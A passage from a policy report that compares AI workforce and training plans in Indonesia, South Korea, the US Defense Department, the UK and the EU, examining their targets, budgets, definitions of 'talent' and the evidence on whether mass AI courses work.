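Indonesia's plan has the neatest arithmetic. Its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs published a national AI roadmap as a white paper in August 2025. A task force of 443 people from government, universities, industry, civil society and the media drafted it. Azhar, in *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, reports that it calls for 100,000 "AI talents" a year, of whom 70% would be end users and 30% developers. The developers then divide into 70% practitioners and 30% specialists. This gives:

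- 70,000 end users a year
- 21,000 practitioners a year (70% of 30,000)
- 9,000 specialists a year (30% of 30,000)

Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the target as 100,000 "AI professionals" a year, which could mislead readers because most of those people would not build AI systems.

The same 70 to 30 split appears at both steps, so it looks more like a rule of thumb than a forecast of what employers need. It also suggests that Indonesia's "specialists" are not equivalent to Japan's "experts". Japan planned for one expert for every 125 people at its applied level, while Indonesia wants one specialist for every 2.3 practitioners. Hardly any country could train 9,000 frontier researchers a year, and Indonesia spends only around 0.4% of its GDP on research and development, so most of its specialists would more plausibly be advanced engineers. If so, the line between specialists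 and practitioners divides the applied layer, and the research layer has no target of its own.

The roadmap also sets a goal of 20 million AI-literate citizens by 2029, roughly 7% of the population. The 70,000 end users a year cannot be the means of reaching it, because they would total 350,000 over the five years from 2025 to 2029, less than 2% of the goal. Reaching 20 million in that time would take 4 million people a year, forty times the entire talent target.

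End users must therefore be better trained than literate citizens, which means Indonesia has four groups. Its end users may resemble Singapore's AI bilingual workers, in that the government counts them as talent even though they do not develop AI. But Singapore ties its group to expertise in a profession, while "end user" implies no expertise. By 2029 the plan would also have produced about 150,000 developers, or one for every 130 or so literate citizens. That ratio matters for whether the users would have suitable systems.

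One official put the shortage at around three million digital workers, according to Apolitical. Even at the full 100,000 a year, filling that gap would take 30 years, and that assumes end users could do the vacant jobs.

The task force looked to Danantara, Indonesia's new sovereign wealth fund, for money. Danantara would design the financing and set up a Sovereign AI Fund. The first phase would pay for fundamental research, trials in public services, and data and computing infrastructure. Later phases would fund universities, companies and start-ups. The first-phase priorities do not include training large numbers of people, although the literacy goal has the earliest deadline.

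The targets were not legally binding when the white paper came out. After a public consultation that drew more than 400 submissions, the government began turning the roadmap into a presidential regulation. In early 2026 the State Secretariat was finalising the text for signature, according to Apolitical. On 28 April the OECD's policy database entry, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), still listed it as a white paper and recorded that an evaluation was planned but had not yet been done. A regulation would set a framework and leave the detailed rules for each sector to ministries. It could make ministries take the targets more seriously, but it would not settle who counts as a specialist unless it defines the term.

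### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea's education ministry announced its "AI for All" plan in November 2025. The ministry wanted to give everyone a basic AI education at each stage of life and also to produce more people with advanced skills. It hopes this will help make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Choi (2025) reports in *South Korea to foster AI talent across all stages of life* that the country ranked sixth overall in the 2024 Global AI Index but only 13th for talent, and that many of its best students choose medicine over science and engineering.

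Basic AI education starts in primary school. The number of "AI-focused schools", which offer extra computing lessons and AI clubs, would rise from 730 to 2,000 by 2028. Thirty universities would get support from 2026 to develop courses that combine AI with other subjects, and to teach students to use AI ethically without depending on it too much. For adults, The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Choi Gyojin* lists more free online courses, wider use of training vouchers, and an increase from 30 to 38 institutions running intensive AI courses for employees.

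Vocational schools come closest to the applied layer. The ministry wants half of the departments in specialised vocational high schools to offer AI courses by 2030, up from 20%. It also planned to select 37 AI bootcamps in 2026, favouring institutions outside the capital region.

For the research layer, South Korea's ministry proposed a fast route to the doctorate. Outstanding students could complete a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate in 5.5 years, compared with more than eight normally, and start work in industry or research in their early to mid-twenties. The ministry also proposed extending support for special AI programmes from 14 to all 27 of the country's science high schools and schools for gifted pupils. The fast route would let each student start a career about three years sooner, but it would not by itself attract anyone who would otherwise have become a physician. The ministry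 has separate measures to keep senior academics in the country, and South Korea also recruits researchers from abroad.

Most of these targets are for numbers of institutions, which makes them easy to check. Anyone can find out whether 2,000 schools have the designation, but a school can gain it without its pupils learning much more. South Korea's plan has no equivalent of Japan's target of 500,000 graduates a year. This avoids false precision about people, but it gives little indication of how many will end up in each layer.

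### Where the 1.4 trillion won goes

The ministry put the plan's budget at 1.4 trillion won (about $960 million), which Choi describes as money for everyone from primary pupils to postgraduate researchers. But Choi also reports 900 billion won for primary and middle schools and 500 billion won for high schools, which together account for the full 1.4 trillion won. That would leave nothing for universities, adults or the fast route to the doctorate, yet the plan includes 30 billion won in 2026 for three national universities to set up AI colleges and buy computing equipment.

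The university money may come on top of the 1.4 trillion, or the school figures may include some spending that Choi lists elsewhere. Neither Choi nor The Asia Business Daily divides the total among literacy, applied system-building and research. If the school figures are right, the great majority of the 1.4 trillion is for schools, and little or none of it is for the fast doctorate, which attracted much of the attention.

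A second ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, funds another part of the system. In 2026 it announced that it would choose 10 "AI-core universities" with a total budget of 25.5 billion won, and it plans to have 30 by 2030 (Digital Today, 2026). Each can receive 3 billion won a year for up to eight years, so the full programme would cost about 90 billion won a year. To avoid funding similar work twice, the ministry excluded nine regional national universities and four science and technology institutes that have their own AI programmes.

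The ministry wants these universities to train two kinds of graduate. "AI specialists" develop and implement AI technology, while "AX (AI transformation) convergence talent" combine AI with another field and apply it there. The universities will create "bridge" courses to bring AI into subjects such as medicine, the humanities and social sciences. They must also teach basic AI to students in every subject, so a single university would teach mass literacy as well as train both kinds of graduate.

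Korea's convergence talent and Singapore's AI bilingual workers are nearly the same idea, applied at different career stages. A Korean nursing student would take a bridge course before starting work, when she has more time to learn the technical side. A Singaporean accountant takes the 30-hour course after years of practice and already knows which parts of the job waste time. Japan's applied level is closer to the Korean version. None of the three countries has shown whether AI training works better before or after people gain work experience.

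South Korea uses the term "AI specialist" more broadly than Indonesia does. It includes people who implement AI, which would presumably cover most of Indonesia's practitioners.

### The textbooks that South Korea dropped

Critics of "AI for All" doubted that it would last, because the government had only recently scrapped its predecessor's plan to bring AI-powered digital textbooks into schools. Yoo (2025), in *In South Korea, new AI talent drive meets old policy flip-flop woes*, argued that the new plan revived long-standing concerns about policy consistency, which often overshadow the country's otherwise strong environment for innovation.

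A government can reject a textbook and still want pupils to learn about AI, so dropping the textbooks does not prove that the government will drop the training. The timing makes the concern more serious, though, because some of the training would outlast the current South Korean president, whose single five-year term ends in 2030. A student who entered university in 2026 on a 5.5-year route would finish in 2031, and an AI-core university chosen in 2026 could receive support until about 2034. The school targets for 2028 are safer, because the government that set them should still be in office.

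Schools also have to decide how much effort to put into a programme that may not last. A head teacher who has just seen one AI project end might reasonably wait a year before reorganising the timetable for the next. The ministry seems to have anticipated some of this, since it lists avoiding confusion from rapid policy changes among its aims and lets teachers increase AI lessons within the existing curriculum while it works on a formal revision.

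### How far the targets can be compared

The table compares the three plans with Japan's. The third column shows the closest matching layer, though several groups fit it only loosely.

| Country | Group | Closest layer | Target | Date | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Users | Literacy | None | – | – |
| Singapore | AI bilingual workers | Literacy, partly applied | 100,000 people | Three years from 2026 | – |
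| Singapore | Tech professionals | Applied | 40,000 people | Three years from 2026 | – |
| Singapore | Practitioners | Applied | Pool of 15,000, from about 4,500 | About end of 2028 | Share of research and talent fund |
| Singapore | Creators | Research | None | – | Over S$1 billion for research and talent, 2025–2030 |
| Indonesia | AI-literate citizens | Literacy | 20 million people | 2029 | – |
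| Indonesia | End users | Literacy | 70,000 a year | Yearly | – |
| Indonesia | Practitioners | Applied | 21,000 a year | Yearly | – |
| Indonesia | Specialists | Applied, partly research | 9,000 a year | Yearly | – |
| South Korea | School pupils | Literacy | 2,000 AI-focused schools | 2028 | 1.4 trillion won |
| South Korea | AI specialists and AX convergence talent | Applied and literacy | 30 AI-core universities | 2030 | 25.5 billion won in 2026 |
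| South Korea | Fast-route doctoral students | Research | None | – | – |
| Japan | Graduates with introductory competence | Literacy | 500,000 a year | 2025 | – |
| Japan | Graduates who apply AI in their field | Literacy, partly applied | 250,000 a year | 2025 | – |
| Japan | Experts | Research | 2,000 a year | 2025 | – |

The two figures for practitioners are not comparable, even though they share a label. Singapore's 15,000 covers everyone working in the country at one time, including foreigners, while Indonesia's 21,000 is one year's output. The two countries also define practitioners differently. Singapore classes a machine-learning scientist as a practitioner unless she is eminent enough to be a creator, but Indonesia would probably class her as a specialist. All 30,000 of Indonesia's developers are therefore a better match for Singapore's practitioners, although that figure is also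 a yearly output.

Comparing countries by "talent" leads to bigger errors because they define the word differently. In Indonesia, 70% of the 100,000 people counted as talent are end users. Singapore's 2023 strategy left users out of its talent chapter, but since 2026 Singapore has included some of them. South Korea's education ministry uses the word for a plan that begins with primary-school pupils. A ranking by "AI talent" would put Indonesia far ahead of Singapore, mainly because Indonesia counts people whom Singapore would have left out in 2023.

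Japan's figure of 250,000 is most comparable to Singapore's 100,000 AI bilingual workers and South Korea's convergence talent, though Singapore's figure is a three-year total of people already in work. The Japanese figure is not a count of system-builders, so it is not comparable to either country's practitioners.

The budgets are also hard to compare. Singapore's S$1 billion pays for laboratories as well as training, and most of South Korea's 1.4 trillion won appears to go to schools. Dividing either sum by a number of people would give a cost per person for a group the money was not meant to cover.

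## Why did the US Defense Department train some groups before others?

A pyramid diagram shows roughly how many people a country needs in each layer, but not whom to train first. Japan set the same target year for its school pupils, university students and experts. By contrast, when Congress required the US Department of Defense to write an AI education strategy, the department divided its staff into six types and explained which should be trained first (Department of Defense, 2020).

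The department employs about 3 million people, including service members and contractors, so it has to plan for more people than many small countries do. It also has two advantages over a national government. It can order its staff to take a course, and it chooses most of the software they use at work.

### Six types of worker

The six types are named with verbs because each describes what people do with AI. The table matches the types to the three layers.

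| Type | Who they are | Closest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Senior leaders who set policy and budgets and decide how the department may use AI | None |
| Drive | Managers who oversee buying and delivering AI systems | None |
| Create | Engineers and scientists who build AI tools | Applied and research |
| Embed | Technicians who work beside users and keep systems running | Applied |
| Facilitate | Product managers and designers who make sure a tool meets users' needs | Partly applied |
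| Employ | End users | Literacy |

In the hospital with the AI summaries, the nurse would be an Employ worker and the engineer a Create worker. A technician who stays near the ward to fix faults would be an Embed worker. A Facilitate worker might spend a night shift with the nurses before deciding what a summary should contain.

The hospital's chief executive, a Lead worker, does not fit any of the three layers. A literacy course would help her use a chatbot, but it would not help her decide how much to spend on cleaning up the records or how many errors the hospital can accept. If she decides badly, the engineer may have nothing to build. The layers similarly leave out Drive workers, such as a purchasing manager who writes no code but has to know whether a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy means anything for the hospital's patients.

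One of the department's six types, Create, combines most of the applied layer with the research layer. It covers people who adapt existing models as well as the few who invent new methods. This suits an organisation that mainly wants working systems, but a country that also wants to lead in AI research would have to split the type in two.

The scheme draws heavily on the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission had proposed a workforce model that matched types of worker to the capabilities an agency needs. The model distinguished AI experts, developers, deployment specialists and end users, and the commission also wanted leaders to learn about AI. The Department of Defense's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* recommended that defence leaders use the model to assess needs across the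 force, but left each part of the department to decide how many people of each type it required. The scheme's six types follow the same method, and Embed looks much like the commission's deployment specialist.

### Why leaders came first

The department did not expect to outbid technology companies for the best AI researchers, because those companies could offer far more than a government salary.

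The department also thought that more researchers alone would not deliver AI systems at scale. A researcher can get a model working in a laboratory, but before 10,000 soldiers can use it, somebody has to fund it, specify what it must do, negotiate a contract, get permission to use the data and connect it to a secure network. If those steps are slow, hiring more researchers mostly produces more prototypes that nobody uses.

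The department therefore put senior leaders and product teams first. A product team draws on the Drive group to manage the project, the Create group to build the tool and the Facilitate group to understand its users. Technicians would follow once the department had shared platforms for them to work on. End users would learn about each tool as it arrived.

There is a strong case for training end users later if they have no AI tools to use. A ten-hour course for 3 million people would take 30 million hours, or about 15,000 years of full-time work. In 2020, the course would also have taught AI as it was two years before ChatGPT, and many people would have forgotten what they learned before they had a tool to practise with.

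The same reasoning also counts against training leaders too early. US officers often change posts every two or three years, so a programme manager who took a course in 2020 may have moved on before her programme delivered anything. Leaders might need training more often than technicians do, so training them once at the start may not be enough.

### The first course

The first pilot course began in October 2020 with 84 staff who either buy systems (acquisition) or decide what the systems have to do (requirements). Most of them fit the Drive type. The department started with this group because even a few purchasing staff can influence systems with thousands of users.

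*The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) reports that over the next year the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then coordinated the department's AI work, worked with the armed services to design courses based on the six types. The center hoped eventually to issue certificates of competence in particular kinds of AI work.

Some services began training technicians before the department's plan reached them. The Air Force let its members earn coding certificates online, and the Army set up a software factory that worked with a community college in Texas to teach soldiers to code. The Army also sent people to Carnegie Mellon University for master's degrees in data science, but the military's approval deadline fell after the university's application deadline, and nobody could say whether graduates would go on to jobs that used the degree.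 More places on the course would not have solved these management failures, which support the department's decision to start with the people who run such programmes.

### Workers the department could not find

To train people in order, a planner has to know who belongs to each type. Gehlhaus and colleagues at Georgetown University and the research organisation MITRE interviewed 31 experts in the department and found that it often had no systematic way to identify these people. Neither the civilian nor the military job system had a code for AI, and units that needed someone with AI skills often asked around. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was also struggling to match the six types to the categories in the department's personnel systems.

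Gehlhaus and colleagues tried to estimate the department's civilian AI workforce from 12 occupations, including computer science, mathematics and several kinds of engineering. About 157,000 people worked in these occupations in 2020, roughly 20% of the department's civilian employees. The number of computer scientists had grown by 28.7% since 2016, compared with 8.4% for the civilian workforce as a whole. The researchers concluded that the department already had more AI talent than its leaders realised and was failing to use it.

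This weakens the department's argument about pay, because an organisation that already employs suitable people does not need to outbid anyone for them. But 157,000 is far too high to be a count of AI specialists. The 12 occupations include contracting, purchasing, and management and program analysis, and Gehlhaus and colleagues say they cannot tell how many people in any of the 12 have AI expertise. All the interviewees they asked agreed that the department had hidden talent, but they found some of those interviewees through recommendations from others.

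The Army had tried another method, using software to search résumés, job descriptions, personnel files and code repositories for keywords. It identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. The 12 occupations made up 14% of the Army's 256,000 or so civilians, or about 36,000 people. The occupational method therefore found a third more people than the keyword search, even though it left out everyone in uniform. Both figures could be reasonable estimates of different things, but a planner couldn't use either to work out how many technicians to train.

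The expert group could be very small under a stricter definition. Interviewees counted only two of the Marine Corps' civilian staff as research scientists with AI expertise. The number was low partly because the Marines rely on the Navy for research.

To fix the problem, Gehlhaus and colleagues suggested using the two-digit codes that the department already attached to every post but had not kept up to date. Each post could then have a code for one of the six types. That would be cheaper than building a new personnel system, although someone would still have to decide which type each post was.

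### The audit

Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO found that the department had written descriptions of AI work roles and identified some occupations that do AI work, but had not put anyone in charge of the remaining steps or set a timetable for them. Those steps included entering the roles in its personnel systems and deciding what qualifications they require. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the department could not answer questions such as which positions need people with AI skills.

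GAO made three recommendations:

- The department's chief digital and AI office should give someone responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce.
- The office should set a timetable for doing so.
- The department should bring its staffing plan into line with its other strategies and use the same terms in all of them.

The department partly agreed with all three GAO recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to enter the AI work roles in its systems by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, but said it needed more money to carry out the timetable in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. GAO still lists all three as open and considers only the third partly addressed, because the department has improved its staffing plan but still uses terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for overlapping groups.

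The department can count a technical workforce once it has defined the jobs. In November 2026 Mark Gorak, an official in its information office, said it had defined 79 cybersecurity roles and was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that AI training is becoming compulsory for all of those roles. The department could not yet give comparable figures for AI workers. It may need several more years to do so, since Congress told it in 2015 to identify its cyber workers and the services were still completing that work in 2021.

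The Defense Department approved about 53,200 applications under a scheme that paid civilians to resign in 2025, according to MeriTalk, equivalent to about 7% of its civilian workforce in 2020. Without codes for AI roles, it would be hard to tell how many of those people had AI skills. Losing staff could do extra damage in units that find experts by word of mouth, because those who leave take with them their knowledge of whom to ask.

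### A chatbot for everyone at once

The 2020 strategy assumed that AI tools would reach end users one job at a time. On 9 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened the chatbot platform GenAI.mil to all service members, civilians and contractors. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the platform started with Google's Gemini and that staff could use it to write documents and do research, including with sensitive unclassified information.

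Many staff had no warning before an invitation popped up on their screens, and some suspected a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that at least one senior army official wondered whether hackers had sent it. Security training teaches people not to click on strange pop-ups, so their caution was a good sign, but it also shows how little the department had prepared them.

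Use then grew quickly. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in a talk that by September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 were using generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That same week, the department's AI chief said the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol may have been using an older count, since a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. On either figure, more than half of the department had started using AI within ten months.

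The main objection to training end users last is that a general-purpose chatbot might reach everyone in a morning. A department that waited for tools to arrive before training people could then have millions of untrained users the next day.

The department could reply that it did follow its own rule, because it offered all employees free training on GenAI.mil at the launch. But people could use the chatbot without taking the training, so the number of users does not show how many were trained. In December 2026, a year after the launch, the department was still developing some "very basic" required AI training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on the requirements.

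Training is also harder to design for a chatbot than for a tool with a single purpose. If the Army buys software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail, an instructor can show mechanics the errors it tends to make. But a clerk might use GenAI.mil to draft a letter and an analyst might use it to summarize a long report, and each needs to watch for different mistakes. Staff had also used the platform to create 100,000 AI agents by April 2026, so some people the strategy would class as Employ were already doing a little of the Create group's work.

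Other groups also arrived after the users. By July 2026, a GenAI.mil task force was helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division improve their workflows (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). This resembles the work of Facilitate and Embed workers, and the strategy would have had at least the Facilitate workers in place before the tool. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, two months after the launch (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, has said that he also worries about computing capacity and wants the department to choose models no larger than each task requires.

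None of this proves that untrained staff have done harm with the chatbot. Some of the 500,000 heavy users may have taught themselves well, and the department had good reason not to hold back a useful tool until 3 million people had finished a course. But it probably should have split end-user training in two. A short compulsory course before December 2025 could have taught people to check an AI model's output and to keep certain information out of the model, since they can learn both before they know which model they will get. Lessons on a particular tool or job could have waited until the tool arrived.

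The argument for training leaders early has held up better, because one decision by the defence secretary set the timetable for everyone else, including the trainers. The next decisions will have higher stakes, since Mazol said the department also intends to put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

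## What does mass AI training achieve?

The United Kingdom wants 10 million workers, nearly a third of its workforce, to gain AI skills by 2030. It offers free online courses to every adult and relies on employers and technology companies to bring people in, because it cannot order workers to take a course as the US Defense Department can. The programme, AI Skills Boost, started in June 2025 with a target of 7.5 million. Ministers raised the target to 10 million in January 2026 as new partners joined, including the National Health Service, the country's biggest employer, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. The target includes at least 2 million workers in small and medium-sized firms.

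### Six skills in 20 minutes

The free courses are for the literacy layer. To set a standard for them, the government agency Skills England published a list of six skills that any worker needs in order to use simple AI tools, the Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026):

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI tools for routine tasks, such as drafting messages
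- using simple software that automates work, such as sending reminders
- adjusting how a tool works, including its tone and privacy settings
- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- analysing information with AI, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors

None of the six items on the list requires coding. The list suits chatbots better than Long and Magerko's older list does. But a nurse reading an AI summary most needs to notice what is wrong with it, and that skill is only part of the sixth item.

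Anyone who completes a course covering all six skills receives a virtual badge. Some of the courses take less than 20 minutes, which leaves about three minutes for each skill. In that time the nurse could learn that a summary may leave out an allergy, but she could hardly practise finding the missing allergy in a long patient record.

Skills England intends the badge to assure employers that a worker can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly. Its staff checked the courses, but a learner earns the badge by finishing one, so employers know what the course covered and have to guess how much the worker can do. In *AI Skills Boost*, the agency's chair, Smith (2026), describes the programme as the first of a series, with new apprenticeships to follow, so the government does not expect a short course to be anyone's only training.

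### What the first million completions count

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in January 2026 that people had completed 1,001,147 AI courses. According to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Barclays, reported every AI course they had delivered to their employees, customers and the public since June 2025. These courses ranged from basic literacy to advanced training in data science and machine-learning engineering. The total also includes One Big Thing, a training initiative within government.

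A machine-learning engineer at Microsoft who finishes an advanced course therefore adds one to the total, as does a nurse who finishes a 20-minute introduction, and someone who finishes five courses adds five. DSIT will not break down the figure by company or course because it considers the data commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how many completions belong to the literacy layer or how many people they represent.

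Singapore's Ministry of Education reported both people and course places for 2025, and its figures come to about 1.3 places per person. At that ratio, Britain's million completions would represent about 770,000 people. The true number could be much lower, since one person can easily finish several 20-minute courses in an afternoon.

The figure also does not measure how much training happened because of the programme. When the government announced the first million completions, the head of Microsoft UK said that his company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in Britain. Large technology companies were teaching AI before June 2025 and would presumably have continued without the programme. Skills England published its benchmark on the day of the announcement, so nearly all of the first million completions came before the courses had a public standard to meet.

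In June 2026 the technology secretary announced that course completions had reached 1.7 million by April (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). About 700,000 of those came in the last three months, after a million in the first seven. At the faster pace, completions would pass 10 million in 2029. The target is based on the number of workers trained, so ministers could then announce 10 million completed courses while still being well short of it.

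### The website and its predecessor

The consultancy PwC is the programme's delivery partner (PwC UK, 2026) and designed the programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, with the public innovation agency Innovate UK. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked DSIT how it tracks the number of people who take courses through the website, and for the latest figures. The written answer gave 65,965 registered learners as of 24 April and repeated the January count of courses, but did not include the number of people who had finished a course. If those learners had accounted for all 1.7 million completions, they would have finished an average of about 26 courses each, so most of the training must have taken place elsewhere, probably on the companies' own platforms.

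The website is cheap for a national training programme. Baroness Lloyd, a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, said its contract was worth £4 million, or about £60 for each learner registered in April. The contract also pays for research and for promoting the courses to businesses. The companies don't charge the government for their teaching.

Adult education specialists had seen something similar in 2020, when the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on a "skills toolkit", a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, recalls that the toolkit's published figures counted some web hits as registrations and some people as having completed a course after three minutes on a page. The statistics regulator raised concerns and the department stopped publishing the data. The toolkit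 closed after two years.

Nobody has shown that the new count contains the same mistakes. The companies might record completions strictly, but outsiders cannot check without a breakdown or a common definition. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registrations.

Pember also objected that people soon have to pay for a programme advertised as free. When the website launched, about 60% of its more than 590 courses required a fee. This matters less for beginners, because the benchmarked courses were free, as were all but four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But people who continue past the basics could easily reach a paid course, and those who most need training may be the least able to tell which paid courses are worth the money.

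### The £7.5 billion estimate

DSIT estimates that training 10 million workers could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. It assumes that training raises the value an average worker produces, about £77,000 a year, by 1%. Across 10 million workers, that comes to £7.7 billion a year.

The 1% gain is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so a gain of 0.1% would be worth £770 million. The estimate also assumes that 10 million different people are trained. If the government reached 10 million completions at Singapore's ratio of places to people, it would have trained about 7.7 million people, and a 1% gain would be worth £5.9 billion.

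To support the assumption, DSIT cites International Monetary Fund research which found that AI skills are associated with wages about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. People with AI skills may be better paid for other reasons, such as working for more productive firms, and the skills that employers pay extra for probably take longer than 20 minutes to learn. DSIT calls its estimate highly uncertain and promises to measure the economic returns.

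The government's announcement also included a much larger figure, up to £140 billion a year. This is a separate estimate of what AI could add to the economy in 2030 if businesses adopt it quickly. The calculation does not include training, so the figure does not show what the courses achieve.

### What the US framework adds

The US Department of Labor warns in its 2026 framework that in most workplaces asking for AI literacy "is not enough on its own". Employers may also have to define which AI skills each role needs and how deep those skills should go.

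A hospital might decide that every nurse should know that AI models make mistakes, and that nurses on wards that use AI summaries must also be able to check a summary against the chart. The pharmacy would need a different list of skills. A general course cannot supply either list because its author does not know which tools the hospital uses.

Skills England's benchmark sets out what to teach, and the department recommends teaching it through practice on real tasks, examples from the learner's own industry, and exercises in which people compare AI output with human work. The nurse could write handover notes for a patient, then compare them with the model's version. That exercise would take up most of a 20-minute course, and she would need to repeat it with several patients before she knew which errors to expect.

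In its guidance, the department lets training providers choose their own approach. It asks them to aim for measurable skills but sets no common test, so American programmes could end up reporting completions as well.

### What European law now requires

The European Union went further than either country by placing a legal duty on organisations. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required those that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. A hospital that uses an AI summary tool falls under this duty even if it built none of the software.

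An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened the wording. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They must still consider what their staff already know, how staff use the system, and whom it affects. The hospital must take suitable measures to help the nurse learn, but the duty no longer refers to a level she should reach.

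The change may be smaller than it looks, because the original duty required only the organisation's best effort and did not define "sufficient". A hospital that bought a generic video for all its staff would still have trouble explaining why it suited both a porter and a nurse who relies on AI summaries. The AI Act also separately requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

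### When to test people

Interface, a European think tank, proposed in August 2026 that employers divide AI users into three groups by how they work with AI and what could go wrong, rather than by job title or seniority. All three groups fall within the literacy layer because nobody in them has to build anything. The requirements accumulate from one group to the next.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What they learn | What the employer records |
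|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, their main risks and whom to tell about a problem | That awareness training took place |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | The limits of their particular system and how to check its output | Training on that system, with written reasons for choosing it |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise faults and bias, and when to intervene | An assessment of competence, at least yearly or when the system changes |

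Only the L2 group has to demonstrate its skills. The nurse would probably belong to L1, where a training record and a written justification are enough. If her hospital's tool counted as high-risk, she would need an assessment, and another when the hospital changed models. These repeat assessments are close to the rechecking that Khatri and Khanal propose for everyone, and it would make sense to extend them to any L1 user who could injure someone by missing an error.

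Interface advises against certificates for AI literacy until there is a sound way to measure it. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the existing tests were for students and the general public, that few had been checked beyond basic validity, and that none had been tried across cultures. A certificate based on such a test could encourage employers to treat AI literacy as a formality. Britain has issued badges without waiting for a sound measure.

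There is still a case for the badge, because people like to have something to show for a course and an employer may prefer a weak signal to none. Calling it a certificate of completion would keep these advantages without suggesting that the holder had taken a test.

### What happens to people after training

Ideally, researchers would test a course by offering it to a random half of a group and comparing how well both halves use AI some months later. The best-known experiment that included training, from 2023, is smaller in scope. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write instructions for it.

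The training helped a little on tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product. Graders rated the work of consultants who had only GPT-4 about 38% higher than the work of those without AI, and the work of those who also received the training about 43% higher. The researchers then gave about half of the consultants a business problem on which they expected GPT-4 to mislead people. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the training.

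The model is long out of date and the problem was a deliberate trap, so the percentages are weak evidence about current tools. But the pattern suggests that a mass course could make people's work worse on tasks where the model is wrong, if it increases their confidence faster than their ability to spot errors. Only 21% of British workers told a government survey that they felt confident using AI at work, and Skills England expects its technical skills to make people feel confident and therefore more likely to use AI.

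Longer training may not solve this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice given to a random half of the doctors contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct advice.

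The trial was small, and because every doctor in it had taken the course, it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. But these doctors had 60 times as much AI training as the shortest British course provides, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

Neither experiment followed people back to their jobs or measured their pay, but a British pilot did look at employment. FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* reports that adding digital and AI skills to job-search programmes almost doubled participants' chances of finding work. FutureDotNow, which promotes digital skills, helped to run the pilot and called it a rapid proof of concept. Because the training combined basic digital skills with AI, the result cannot show how much the AI part contributed. The digital part may have mattered more for participants who had trouble with tasks such as attaching a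 CV to an email.

The British government's own evaluations are at an early stage. It invested £7.4 million in a fund that paid part of the cost of AI training for small and medium-sized firms in business services. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* covers how the fund operated and where the firms stood at the start, which is the baseline for measuring any change. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, told parliament in April 2026 that most evaluations of government-funded AI courses were still under way. For the free company courses in AI Skills Boost, he promised only that the government would continue to track delivery.

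Lloyd has described broader plans to judge the website's value for money, using surveys about improved skills and measures of productivity such as time saved. Surveys are a weak test of AI literacy, because people who miss a model's errors don't know they missed them. The NHS could run a better test at little cost. It could offer a course to half the nurses on 50 wards a few months before the rest, then give all of them 20 summaries with known mistakes and count the mistakes each nurse caught.

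### Training without a tool

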